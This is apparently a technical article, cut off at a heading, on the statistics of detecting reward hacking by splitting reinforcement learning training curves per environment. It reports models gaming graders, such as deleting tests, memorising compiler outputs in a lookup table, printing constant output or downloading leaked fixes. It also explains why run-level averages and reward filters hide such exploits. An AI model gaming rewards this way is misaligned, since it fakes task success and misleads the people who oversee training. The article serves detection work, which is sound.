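# The statistical cost of splitting reinforcement learning training metrics by task

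## Training on many environments and the curves used to watch it

During the reinforcement learning stage of a language model's training, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A run can use a single kind of task, such as mathematics problems with known answers, but many large runs now mix dozens, hundreds or thousands of kinds. Engineers follow these runs on a few curves that plot one number per training step, such as the average reward over all the model's attempts in that step. These averages hide what happens within one kind of task. Engineers can split the curves by kind, but then each curve rests on few attempts, and there are hundreds of curves to judge. The resulting noise, false alarms and delay depend largely on the size of the run.

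### The training loop

An environment is a family of tasks with its own grader. In *INTELLECT-3*, the technical report on a 106-billion-parameter model, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) build each environment from a dataset of tasks, a method for running an attempt, and a rubric that scores the finished attempt. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) replace the dataset with a program that generates unlimited problems. Their sorting environment gives the model an array of numbers to sort without running code, then compares the answer with the output of an ordinary sorting program. It counts as one environment no matter how many arrays it generates.

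At each training step the training program draws a batch of tasks from the environments. For every task the model makes several separate attempts, called rollouts. A rollout may be one written answer or several hours of work with tools. The rollouts for one task form a group, and the grader gives each of them a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of an open training library, gives the next operation in the common method GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The program compares each reward rᵢ with the other rewards in its group:

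Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The result, Aᵢ, is the rollout's advantage. If 4 of 16 rollouts pass, the passes get an advantage of about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. The algorithm changes the weights to raise the probability of tokens (word pieces) in rollouts with positive advantage and lower it for tokens in rollouts with negative advantage. The advantage does not depend on how a rollout got its reward.

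When every rollout in a group passes, or every one fails, the rewards have no spread and the group provides no training signal. Zeng and colleagues discard such groups and keep sampling until the batch is full. A reward curve averaged over the remaining groups therefore measures something different from one averaged over all the groups the model attempted.

In large runs, a training step also may not correspond to a single version of the model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a 120-billion-parameter model, describes a setup in which some processors generate rollouts continuously while others update the weights. The generating processors switch to the new weights before their current rollouts are finished, so one rollout can contain tokens from different versions of the model, although NVIDIA keeps the generating copy at most one version behind. Each point on a curve describes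 the rollouts used in one update, some of which began under older weights.

### Reward, policy KL and entropy

The reward curve plots the mean reward of the rollouts in each training step. Two other curves describe the model's output distribution, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to each possible next token.

Policy KL measures how far that distribution has moved from a reference model's, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The list of logged metrics in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defines it as the average KL divergence between the two models, calculated on the completions. For a token y that the trained model π produced after the context c, the simplest estimate is

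log π(y | c) − log π_ref(y | c)

averaged over tokens. The true value is zero when the two models agree everywhere. If the trained model gives its chosen tokens typically 1.1 times the probability that the reference gives them, the average comes to about 0.095. The label on a dashboard needs checking, because some software uses the same two letters for something else. RLinf's *Training Metrics*, the documentation of another training library, lists an approximate KL between the old and the new policy, which measures the size of a single update and not the distance travelled since the start. Some runs have no policy KL curve at all. NVIDIA's *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)*, the published configuration of Nemotron 3 Super's main stage, sets the penalty on KL to 0, and some libraries log the quantity only when the penalty is in use.

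Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. It is calculated as −Σ p log p over the vocabulary for each generated token, then averaged over those tokens. It is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and log 4, or about 1.39, when the model divides its probability evenly among four tokens. Falling entropy means the model has settled on a narrower range of outputs.

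Engineers also use these curves to adjust training. During the run that *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes, Xiaomi's team loosened or tightened the limits on each update whenever entropy left its normal range. In *Avalon-M1*, a report on training one model to act as a whole organisation of agents, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) use a separate reward curve for each environment to decide which tasks to sample. Their sampler draws more tasks from environments whose mean reward has been rising or falling over a horizon of about 140 steps. It therefore also gives a larger share of the batch to an environment whose reward is rising because the model has found a way round the grader.

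### Exploits

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines reward hacking as earning high reward without completing the intended task. In software tasks, where hidden tests decide the reward, known exploits of this kind include deleting the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a model that had to fix a bug in an old version of the testing tool pytest. The model installed a newer release and inspected its source code, which already contained the fix.

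Zarov and colleagues describe stranger tricks. In an environment where the task is to write a C compiler, one agent ran an existing compiler over the public test programs and stored the outputs in a lookup table. This scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. In another, where the task is to write an interpreter for WebAssembly programs, a program that printed "error" for every input scored three quarters as much as the best honest attempt, and 53 of 225 sessions finished with exactly the same score as that program. Each trick depends on a defect in one grader or one sandbox, so it works only in one environment or a few similar ones.

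An exploit can spread quickly once the model has produced it. Suppose that 15 of the 16 rollouts in a group fail without cheating and one passes by using an exploit. The formula above gives that one rollout an advantage of nearly 4, more than twice what a pass earns in a group with four passes. *SimHack* (2026), a study of how to predict the onset of reward hacking, treats hacking as something that develops over training, since a model that hardly hacks at the start may discover an exploit and amplify it rapidly. It dates the onset to the first step at which half of the sampled rollouts hack. This marker is sensible for a single environment, but in a run with a hundred environments, an exploit that works in only one of them would never bring the share of hacking rollouts to half.

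### How large the runs are

Nemotron 3 Super was trained on 21 environments, with 256 tasks per step and 16 rollouts per task, for a total of 4,096 rollouts per step. Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1-Mini on 147 environments for 200 steps, starting with 200 groups of 16 rollouts per step and later using up to 900 groups. Zeng and colleagues built RLVE-Gym, a collection of 400 environments, and their sampler draws each environment with equal probability.

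Several published efforts are larger in some respect. *TRON* (2026) trains on 520 visual reasoning environments, with 8 pass-or-fail rollouts per task, on a single machine with four GPUs, so training on this many environments no longer requires a big laboratory. *Agent World Model* (2026) generates 1,000 environments and runs 1,024 instances per step, about one per environment. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports 1,827 synthetic environments for general agents, and *Agent-World* (2026) trains on up to 1,978. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) generates 3,300 environments at a few cents each, although its main training run uses only three families of them.

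These counts do not all measure the same thing. A general-agent environment in *MiMo-V2.6* is a workspace with its own files and tools, while a software-repair environment in *Coding or Cheating?* is a single issue in a single repository. A thousand such environments might form a few dozen families of tasks that share a grader.

Batches have also grown. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) both use a global batch of 8,192, double that of Nemotron 3 Super, and give the breadth of the environments as the reason. *MiMo-V2.6* uses 1,568 tasks per step with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts. Only 12% of its tasks are general tool use, which leaves fewer than 200 per step for a pool of thousands of general-agent environments. If those tasks come only from that pool, most of its environments contribute nothing to a given step.

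The evidence favors training on many environments together, although training on fewer at a time would be the simplest way to avoid the problem. NVIDIA found that training on all 21 environments together gave stable gains, while training on one alone caused severe regressions on other benchmarks. In *Agent-World*, the average score over four test domains rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. The gains slowed after 500 environments but continued.

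### One environment in the run average

The following example of the effect on the curves assumes 147 environments sampled equally, 200 steps, 200 groups of 16 rollouts per step, and rewards of 0 or 1. The counts are Avalon-M1-Mini's starting settings. Equal sampling and pass-or-fail rewards are simplifications, because the real sampler changed the environments' shares during training and the real rewards had very different scales.

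The run average is the mean reward over all environments at one step. If environment k supplies a share wₖ of the rollouts and has mean reward mₖ, the run average is Σ wₖmₖ, and a rise of δ in that environment's mean reward raises the run average by wₖδ. With equal shares across 147 environments, wₖ is 1/147, so an exploit that raises one environment's pass rate by 0.2 raises the run average by 0.2/147, or about 0.0014.

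A rise of 0.2 in an environment's mean score is realistic. Zarov and colleagues removed the leaked solutions from the version history in OpenSWE, a software environment, but in 24 of the 66 sessions in a later audit, the model fetched the repository or the fix from the internet. Those sessions averaged 0.58 and the others 0.05. If those 24 had also averaged 0.05 without the download, the environment's mean would have been about 0.19 lower. This comparison is rough because the two groups of sessions may have had different tasks.

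Ordinary learning easily hides an exploit that changes the run average by 0.0014. If the run average climbs from 0.40 to 0.50 over 200 steps, it gains an average of 0.0005 per step, so three steps of learning add more than the exploit does. A shift in the mix of environments can hide the exploit too. Moving one percent of the batch from an environment with a pass rate of 0.2 to one with a pass rate of 0.8 raises the run average by 0.006, even if the model doesn't change.

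Opportunities for such exploits are common. Zarov and colleagues audited rollout records rather than curves and found 60 environments that returned some form of the reference answer to the model, most often in feedback text, tool results or error messages. A leak makes an exploit possible, but the model's reward may not have risen in all 60. Still, the count makes it likely that a run this broad contains several weak graders at once.

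Even when a team measures exploits directly, averaging over the run still dilutes the result. In *MiMo-V2.6* the share of trajectories with confirmed hacking stays below 2% throughout. In the worked example one environment supplies 0.7% of the rollouts, so a run-wide share of 2% could include two environments where every rollout is an exploit. Some laboratories already track more than the run average for reasons like this. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) mentions monitoring reinforcement learning tasks across their full lifecycle.

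### A little statistics

Judging whether a curve has moved requires knowing how much it varies by chance. The standard error of an average is the typical distance between that average and the value that endless sampling would give. For n independent pass-or-fail rollouts with pass rate p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With the worked example's 3,200 rollouts per step and a pass rate of 0.5, the standard error of the run average is 0.0088. The exploit changes the run average by 0.0014, which is less than a sixth of that. The true standard error is larger than 0.0088 because rollouts of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

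A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing relevant has changed. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Zarov and colleagues report that an organisation of agents beat a single agent by a mean of 3.6 points over 16 benchmarks, with p = 0.03. If the organisation made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up about 3 times in 100. The p-value is not the probability that the organisation makes no difference, which also depends on how plausible an effect was beforehand.

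A monitoring rule raises a flag whenever the p-value falls below some threshold, often 0.05. A flag on an environment where nothing relevant has changed is a false alarm, and a threshold of 0.05 produces false alarms in 5% of tests on unchanged environments. Power is the probability that the rule raises a flag when a change of a given size has occurred. Lowering the threshold reduces both the false alarm rate and the power.

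The rule rarely detects the exploit when applied to the run average at a single step. If the team knows that the earlier pass rate was exactly 0.5 and looks only for rises, a flag at the 0.05 threshold requires a rise of about 0.0145, ten times what the exploit produces. The power is about 7%, compared with a 5% chance of flagging a run with no exploit. Averaging over a hundred steps would bring the exploit's rise to about one and a half standard errors, but only if nothing else in the run changed in the meantime, and the model is supposed to change during training.

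The exploit shows as the full 0.2 on its own environment's curve, but each curve is based on less data. Splitting a step's 3,200 rollouts leaves about 22 per environment, from between one and two tasks on average. *Player-1* (2026), a study of agents that play video games, also divides its data this way in a planned experiment with 256 episodes per step, where each environment receives 128 episodes when there are 2 environments and 16 when there are 16. Splitting also increases the number of curves. Tracking reward, policy KL and entropy for 147 environments produces 441 curves, which contain 88,200 readings over 200 steps, each with its own chance of a false alarm.

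## How much data each environment supplies, and when splitting pays

Rollouts of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so sixteen attempts at one problem provide much less information about an environment than one attempt at each of sixteen problems. The size of this difference determines how noisy the split curves are. Whether splitting is still worthwhile depends mostly on how many environments a change affects.

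### The worked example

In the worked example, each of the 147 environments gets per step an average of 200/147 = 1.36 groups of 16 rollouts, or 21.8 rollouts. Over the 200 steps, that averages 272 groups per environment.

Each environment receives an average of 1.36 groups per step. If the training program assigns groups in rotation, an environment gets one group in some steps and two in others. If the program picks an environment at random for each group, the count varies more. An environment then has a 26% chance of receiving no groups in a given step, so about 38 of the 147 curves have a gap there. The calculations below use the average, which slightly understates the noise.

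The example makes two simplifying assumptions, equal sampling and pass-or-fail rewards. Equal sampling makes every environment's curve equally noisy. With pass-or-fail rewards and a pass rate of p, the standard deviation of a single reward is √(p(1 − p)), which is at most 0.5. The example uses that maximum. In an environment where only 5% of rollouts pass, the standard deviation is 0.22, and every standard error below shrinks by more than half. Real rewards also take values other than 0 and 1. For example, Zarov and colleagues subtract penalties for malformed tool calls and for hiring fewer agents than the task's budget allows.

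### What a group of rollouts is worth

Take a group of m rollouts of one task. Each reward has variance σ², and any two rewards in the group have correlation r. The variance of their sum contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the group's mean:

Var(group mean) = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The first factor is the variance that m independent rollouts would have. The bracketed factor is the design effect, a standard quantity in survey sampling, where interviewers often question several people in the same household or village. Dividing the number of rollouts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

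With 16 rollouts and r = 0, the design effect is 1 and the group is worth 16 independent rollouts. With r = 1, every rollout repeats the first and the group is worth one. At r = 0.5, the design effect is 8.5 and the group is worth 1.88. Doubling it to 32 rollouts raises that only to 1.94. Enlarging a group adds little because its effective size cannot exceed 1/r. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measures the same ceiling in language models that judge an answer repeatedly, where ten ratings of one answer were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

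For the same number of rollouts, using more tasks with fewer rollouts each would give better curves and a less noisy training signal. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of rollouts and a fixed baseline for each task, the variance of the weight update is lowest with one rollout per task. GRPO needs several rollouts of each task to calculate an advantage, so it still produces the clustered data that make monitoring hard.

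The correlation comes from differences in difficulty. Suppose task i has its own pass probability pᵢ, and its rollouts are independent once pᵢ is known. Two rollouts of the same task then correlate only because they share pᵢ, and with a mean pass rate of p,

r = Var(pᵢ) / [p(1 − p)]

r is 0 if all tasks are equally hard, and 1 if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) covers an intermediate case, in which pass probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between tasks is then 1/12 out of a total of 1/4, so r is 1/3.

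A more realistic spread has many tasks with pass probabilities near 0 and many near 1. The beta distribution, a distribution over probabilities with parameters α and β, can describe this spread, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the correlation r as 1/(α + β + 1). Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p fits the pass probabilities of individual benchmark questions well. These parameters add up to 1, so r is one half whatever the mean pass rate p, as the worked example assumes.

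### Measured correlations

Measured values of r on benchmarks range from about 0.3 to 0.95. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found values from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On about 80% of the problems, all five runs passed or all five failed. By the design effect formula, treating all the runs as independent would make the error bars too narrow by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.744) = 1.99. Resampling whole problems from their data gave a similar factor, 2.05.

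*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that search the web and use tools, with 64 attempts at each question for most models. On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks, r ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. GPT-4o had the lowest value on the hardest level, where it passed 6.6% of the time and its successes were scattered over the questions. On FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents, r ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. The paper also gives a standard error formula that treats all attempts as independent, an assumption these correlations rule out.

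Training data are likely to have a lower r than the programming benchmark did, because reinforcement learning usually samples at a higher temperature than the 0.3 that Zhou and colleagues used. A higher temperature makes a model's attempts at the same task vary more, so luck within a task accounts for more of the variation. At the other extreme, Miller sets the temperature to zero in the example with evenly spread pass probabilities, which makes every task a certain pass or a certain fail and raises r from one third to 1.

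An environment is also narrower than a benchmark, which can lower r. In grade-school mathematics problems that a program generates from templates by changing names and numbers, the template explains about three quarters of the variance in difficulty (Qiu, 2026, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*). An environment built from one such template would have tasks of similar difficulty, so two rollouts of the same task would have less in common beyond what all rollouts in the environment share. In the software repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, a task's repository explains only 3% of the variance in results for the median system, so splitting software tasks by repository would leave r almost as high as before.

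One statistic from actual training data supports a value of r near 0.5. With r = 0.5 and a mean pass rate of 0.5, the beta distribution predicts that 28% of groups of 16 will be all passes or all failures. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculates a share of 32% for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 training problems with recorded pass rates for an 8-billion-parameter model. Those pass rates come from a fixed model, not from a run in progress.

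A team can also estimate r from its own groups. Sixteen rollouts per task are nearly enough. For GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, the estimate was 0.43 from two attempts per question, 0.32 from 16 and 0.30 from 64. The number of tasks is the harder constraint, because one group gives no information about how an environment's tasks differ, and two groups give very little. Qiu reports that 95% error bars calculated by resampling repositories contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Error bars that used a correlation from earlier results came close to 95% in both cases. A team that splits its curves can likewise estimate r from many earlier steps, or from many similar environments, and apply it to each new reading.

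### Standard errors for each environment

In the worked example, dividing an environment's 21.8 rollouts by 8.5 gives an effective sample size of 2.6. The standard error of its mean reward at one step is therefore 0.5/√2.6, or about 0.31. The run average uses all 3,200 rollouts, equivalent to 376 independent ones, so its standard error is 0.026. The environment's standard error is larger by a factor of √147, or about 12, whatever the value of r, as long as r is the same everywhere.

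Larger batches and fewer environments both reduce the standard error for each environment. At 900 groups per step, the most that Zarov and colleagues used, each of the 147 environments gets 6.1 groups and the standard error falls to 0.15. Nemotron 3 Super uses 256 groups across 21 environments. If shares were equal, each environment would get 12.2 groups and the standard error would be 0.10. The table shows how these results depend on r, with a reward standard deviation of 0.5 throughout.

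| Correlation r | Worth of one group of 16 | One environment, worked example | One environment, 900 groups per step | One environment, Nemotron 3 Super | Run average, worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.026 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.035 |

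The exact value of r matters less than whether a team accounts for it. Increasing r from 0.3 to 0.75 raises the standard error by half, but ignoring the correlation when r = 0.5 understates the standard error by a factor of almost three. Miller found a similar effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, where accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error.

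A single reading with a standard error of 0.31 is almost useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. The usual 95% interval, two standard errors either way, would run from below 0 to above 1. Such intervals also assume a bell curve, which fits poorly with so few tasks because more than a quarter of one-group readings would be exactly 0 or exactly 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that error bars of this kind are usually far too small with fewer than a few hundred data points. An engineer can trust comparisons measured in standard errors only after averaging an environment's readings over many steps.

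Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* that the plain average over a small subgroup is noisy but unbiased, so its error shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. Estimates that borrow data from other subgroups can be closer to the true value on average, but they introduce some bias.

### When splitting pays

The noise in a curve matters only in relation to the change that an engineer hopes to see in it. Suppose that K environments have equal shares and equally noisy curves, each with standard error s, and that the mean reward rises by δ in j of them. On the curve of an affected environment, the rise is δ/s standard errors. The run average rises by jδ/K, and its standard error is s/√K, so there the rise is jδ/(s√K) standard errors. The ratio of the two is

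(δ/s) ÷ (jδ/(s√K)) = √K / j

For an exploit confined to one of 147 environments, the ratio is 12, because splitting multiplies the signal by 147 and the noise by 12. The rise of 0.2 discussed earlier is 0.64 standard errors on the environment's own curve and 0.05 on the run average. The ratio does not depend on r, the size of the rise, or the number of steps in each reading. It falls to 1 when the change affects 12 environments.

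The comparison so far ignores the number of curves. A team that watches only the run average can flag a rise of 1.64 standard errors and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 147 curves it has to demand about 3.4 standard errors from each to keep the overall chance near 5%, because each curve is another opportunity for a false alarm. The two methods then need the same δ when

3.4 × s = 1.64 × s√K / j

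With K = 147, this gives j = 5.9. If a change affects fewer than about six environments, a split curve reaches its threshold at a smaller δ than the run average does. If it affects only one, the split curve's advantage shrinks from a factor of 12 to about 6, which is still large.

The break-even of six environments is conservative because it compares the run average with one particular split curve. If a change affects ten environments, any of ten curves can cross the threshold, and noise will push some of them higher than others. If the criterion is instead an even chance that at least one affected curve raises a flag, the break-even rises to between ten and eleven environments. A flag on a split curve also shows which environment is affected, whereas after a flag on the run average the team has to search 147 environments.

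In a larger run, a change must affect more environments before the average detects it better than the per-environment metrics do, but this break-even number grows more slowly than the number of environments in the run. By the stricter calculation that gave six, it is between two and three environments out of 21, nine out of 400, and 13 out of 1,000.

The run average is much better than the split curves at detecting changes spread across environments. If the pass rate rises by 0.05 in every environment, perhaps because the model has learned to format its answers properly, the run average rises by almost two standard errors and crosses its threshold in a single step. Each split curve rises by only 0.16 standard errors, which is too little to detect. The two views therefore complement each other, and using both raises their thresholds only slightly. If the 5% allowance for false alarms is divided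 evenly between them, the threshold for the run average rises from 1.64 to 1.96 standard errors and the threshold for the split curves from 3.40 to 3.58.

An exploit confined to one environment is still hard to detect in the worked example. Even one that lifts the environment's pass rate from 0.5 to 1 moves its curve by only 1.6 standard errors in one step, less than half the threshold. At 900 groups per step, the same jump just about reaches the threshold. In a run the size of Nemotron 3 Super's, with 21 curves and a threshold of only 2.8 standard errors, a rise of 0.3 is enough. Anyone monitoring a run like the worked example has to combine many steps before a split curve can cross the threshold, and the exploit continues to shape the model in the meantime.

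### Environments with unequal data

Real runs give environments different amounts of data. For an environment with share wₖ of the rollouts, the standard error is proportional to 1/√wₖ, so a quarter of the usual share doubles the noise. The advantage of its own curve over the run average becomes 1/√wₖ, which is about 12 for a share of 1/147, 3 for a share of 10%, and 32 for a share of 0.1%. Small environments have the noisiest curves in the run, and they gain the most from splitting only because an exploit there barely changes the average.

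Some environments have less data because they join training late. Zarov and colleagues added many of their open-source environments partway through training, as other groups released them. An environment that joins the worked example at step 150 has 50 steps of data by the end, a quarter of what the others have, so an average over its whole history is twice as noisy as theirs. It also has no data from before the model had learned from the other environments, which makes its normal level harder to establish. Adding it also leaves fewer rollouts for the other environments, so their curves become a little noisier.

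Curricula, the rules that decide which tasks come when, change which tasks an environment contains and how many. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA removed the prompts that the model already answered correctly every time and sorted the rest by difficulty. It also ran the main stage in three parts, each with a different blend of data. Removing the easiest prompts makes the remaining ones more alike, and sorting does the same for the prompts within each step, so both should lower r and make each reading more precise. But sorting also makes the pass rate drift as harder tasks arrive, even if the model does not change.

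Small task pools are another complication. The 147 environments contain 2.2 million tasks in total, but four of them, in industry and infrastructure, share just 199. At 272 groups per environment, training would go through a pool of about 50 tasks more than five times. Zarov and colleagues sample every task before repeating any, so the first pass through a small pool is more representative than independent draws would be. The simple design effect does not account for this. In Qiu's tests, omitting the correction for limited pools gave errors of 13 to 21% on the mathematics problems and 25 to 35% on SWE-bench.

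Slow rollouts mainly affect when data arrives. In the Avalon run, a group could begin under the weights of one step and finish several steps later, and the time limit for a rollout grew from two hours to just over five. NVIDIA's setup sends a batch to the training processors as soon as enough rollouts are complete, so quick tasks fill the first batches after training starts or the sampling shares change, before long tasks arrive. Once the shares settle, slow groups arrive as often as they begin, and their environment loses no data. Its curve still lags behind the others, so an exploit found in five-hour rollouts shows up later than one found at the same step in five-minute rollouts.

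### When the reward decides the sample size

Some training methods set the amount of data for each task according to its reward, the same quantity the curves display. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the largest possible update from a task is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, so rollouts of tasks with mixed results are the most useful for training. Choosing data this way makes monitoring harder, however.

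One drawback of giving more rollouts to promising tasks is lower precision. Group sizes become unequal, and the extra rollouts in a large group add little information about the environment. At r = 0.5, two groups of 16 are equivalent to 3.8 independent rollouts, while a group of 4 and a group of 28, also 32 rollouts in total, are equivalent to 2.5.

The more serious problem is that filters can hide an exploit. Zarov and colleagues drop every group whose rewards are all equal. Such groups become more common as the model masters its tasks, according to Bay and Yearick, and an exploit that works every time also makes them more common. Suppose an exploit raises an environment's pass rate from 0.5 to 0.9, with pass probabilities that follow the beta distribution before and after. The share of groups with no spread grows from 28% to 72%, and the mean reward over the remaining groups rises only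 to about 0.68. A curve calculated after the filter shows less than half of the change and rests on fewer groups. If every rollout used the exploit successfully, no groups would remain and the curve would end.

Pilot-Commit, the method in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), filters earlier. It makes a few pilot rollouts of each task and uses the remaining budget only on tasks whose pilot pass rate is in a chosen range. This leaves out tasks that the model has nearly solved, along with tasks that only look nearly solved because an exploit has just made them easy. The remedy for both methods is to record the mean reward over all groups, or all pilot rollouts, before filtering. Plotting the number of groups that the filter removes from each environment also helps, since a sudden increase is a sign that some tasks have become easy.

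Avalon's environment sampler poses a different problem because its draws depend on rewards from earlier steps. At each step, it divides the change in an environment's mean reward by that environment's recent standard deviation and limits the result to between −6 and 6. It then adds this value, with a weight of 0.007, to a running average called the momentum. The chance of drawing an environment is proportional to exp(|momentum|/0.1), so an environment with a momentum of 0.1 or −0.1 gets 2.7 times as many groups as one with a momentum of 0. In the worked example, that would reduce its standard error from 0.31 to 0.19.

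This can help a monitor. A jump that reaches the limit of 6 raises the momentum from 0 to 0.042 and the environment's sampling weight by about half. Environments that have long returned the same reward reach the limit easily because their recent standard deviation is tiny, so when an exploit first earns reward on an impossible task, that environment gets the full boost. But the momentum fades once the reward stops changing. After an exploit has spread to every rollout, the reward curve is flat, and the sampler gives the environment fewer groups just when the new reward level could be measured.

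The link between reward and sample size also biases pooled averages over several steps. Suppose an environment has a true pass rate of 0.5, and its first group scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sampler gives it three groups in the next step after a 1 and one group after a 0. Pooling all the groups gives an expected average of 0.625 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, or about 0.44 overall. This is below the true rate because a first score of 1 gets only a quarter of the weight, while a first score of 0 gets half. Weighting the two steps equally gives an expected average of 0.5, but the average is noisier because a step with one group then counts as much as a step with three.

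## What normal reward, KL and entropy curves look like in a single environment

A team can detect an exploit from an average over many steps only if it knows how the curve would have looked without one. Curves also change during normal training, so a test against "no change" would eventually flag every environment where training works. For example, Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning of its MAI-Thinking-1 model so that the score would climb log-linearly over many thousands of steps, with each doubling of the step count adding about the same amount.

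### Choosing a baseline

A baseline is the curve a team expects when nothing is wrong, and the simplest one comes from the environment's own recent readings. In the worked example, one step's reading has a standard error s of 0.31, so the difference between the mean of the latest 20 steps and the mean of the 20 before has a standard error of 0.31 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.10. An exploit that raised the mean by 0.2 would therefore stand out by about two standard errors. This comparison also counts ordinary learning as a change. That is harmless for an environment that gains 0.0005 per step, which rises by only 0.01 between the two windows. But an environment that climbs from 0.1 to 0.8 in 50 steps rises by 0.28, more than the exploit would add.

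The team can allow for learning by fitting a straight line to the earlier steps and extending it. With a earlier steps and b later ones, whose midpoints lie d steps apart, the standard error of the difference between the later mean and the extended line is

s × √(1/a + 1/b + 12d²/(a³ − a))

The last term comes from uncertainty about the slope. With 20 steps on each side, it raises the standard error from 0.10 to 0.26, and the exploit no longer stands out. Using 60 earlier steps brings the standard error down to 0.12, but learning is less likely to follow a straight line for that long. Also, if an exploit spreads slowly over those 60 steps, its rise becomes part of the fitted trend, and the extended line predicts that the rise will continue.

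Another option is to subtract the run average from the environment's curve, which removes any change that all environments share. With K environments that each have noise variance s², the variance of the difference is s²(1 − 1/K), so the subtraction adds no noise. But environments learn at different times. One that already passes 95% of the time has little room to improve, so when the run average climbs from 0.40 to 0.50, its deviation falls by up to 0.1 even though nothing has happened there. Using log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), corrects for this ceiling, because the shift that raises 0.40 to 0.50 raises 0.95 only to 0.966. It does not help when the model makes no progress in an environment until step 120 and then improves quickly.

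A forecast from an earlier run on the same environments can include such late starts, as long as the new run resembles the old one. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) shows how easily two runs can differ. In the first, the reward on held-out tasks, which the model does not train on, peaked at 0.581 at step 430. In the second, on a filtered subset of harder problems, it peaked at 0.247 at step 120 and fell to 0.097 by step 150. A forecast based on the first run would have been far too high for the second. Environments added partway through training, as many were in the Avalon run, may have no earlier run to forecast from. If the earlier run contained an exploit, the forecast includes that too, so the same exploit looks normal in the new run.

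The environment's own trend is the safest default because it works even if environments or runs don't resemble each other. The other two baselines are more useful for interpreting a flag, for example by showing that the same environment's metric also jumped at step 120 in the previous run.

### Reward

In many environments, the reward stays near one end of its scale for much of a run. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which turns scientific codebases into training environments, reports nearly bimodal rewards, with most groups containing almost all zeros or almost all ones. This implies a correlation r near 1 between rollouts of the same task, so each group gives little more information than a single rollout.

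The noise also changes as the model learns. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward is 0.22 at a pass rate of 5%, rises to 0.5 at 50%, and falls again as the model masters the environment. The distance between an alarm limit and the mean therefore has to change with the pass rate. If a team sets the limit three standard errors above the mean at a pass rate of 5%, then moves it up with the mean but keeps the same distance, the limit is only 1.3 standard errors away at a pass rate of 50%.

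When the pass rate is near zero, even a correct standard error is a poor guide to how often large spikes occur. With the beta distribution used earlier, 84% of groups contain no passes when the pass rate is 5%. A normal reward curve built from one group per step is therefore flat at zero with occasional tall spikes. The reward is more than three standard errors above its mean in 3.5% of steps, about 26 times as often as a bell curve predicts. An alarm for such an environment should use the actual distribution of group scores, which the team can collect from earlier steps.

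When the model already passes most of the time in an environment, an exploit can raise the reward only slightly. At a 95% pass rate, an exploit can add at most 0.05 to the mean reward, and it may add nothing if the model uses it in place of honest solutions.

The spread of rewards within groups is a possible second signal. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026), a practitioner's guide to monitoring, calls it the most important metric for GRPO and treats a sudden drop as a frequent sign of a shortcut. But the spread also falls when the model learns to do the task properly. For pass-or-fail rewards, the average variance within groups is (1 − r)p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. At r = 0.5, it falls from 0.125 to 0.045 when p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, whatever caused the rise. Unless r also changes, this curve adds no information to the mean reward.

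Many rewards combine several parts, such as format, correctness and style. According to von Csefalvay, models almost always learn these parts one by one, so a healthy reward curve would rise several separate times. Plotting each part separately shows which one moved, but adds more curves. For graded scores, it also helps to keep the full distribution, because Zarov and colleagues found that a large cluster of sessions at one exact score usually comes from a constant answer. The mean can't distinguish such a cluster from a range of scores around the same value.

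### Policy KL

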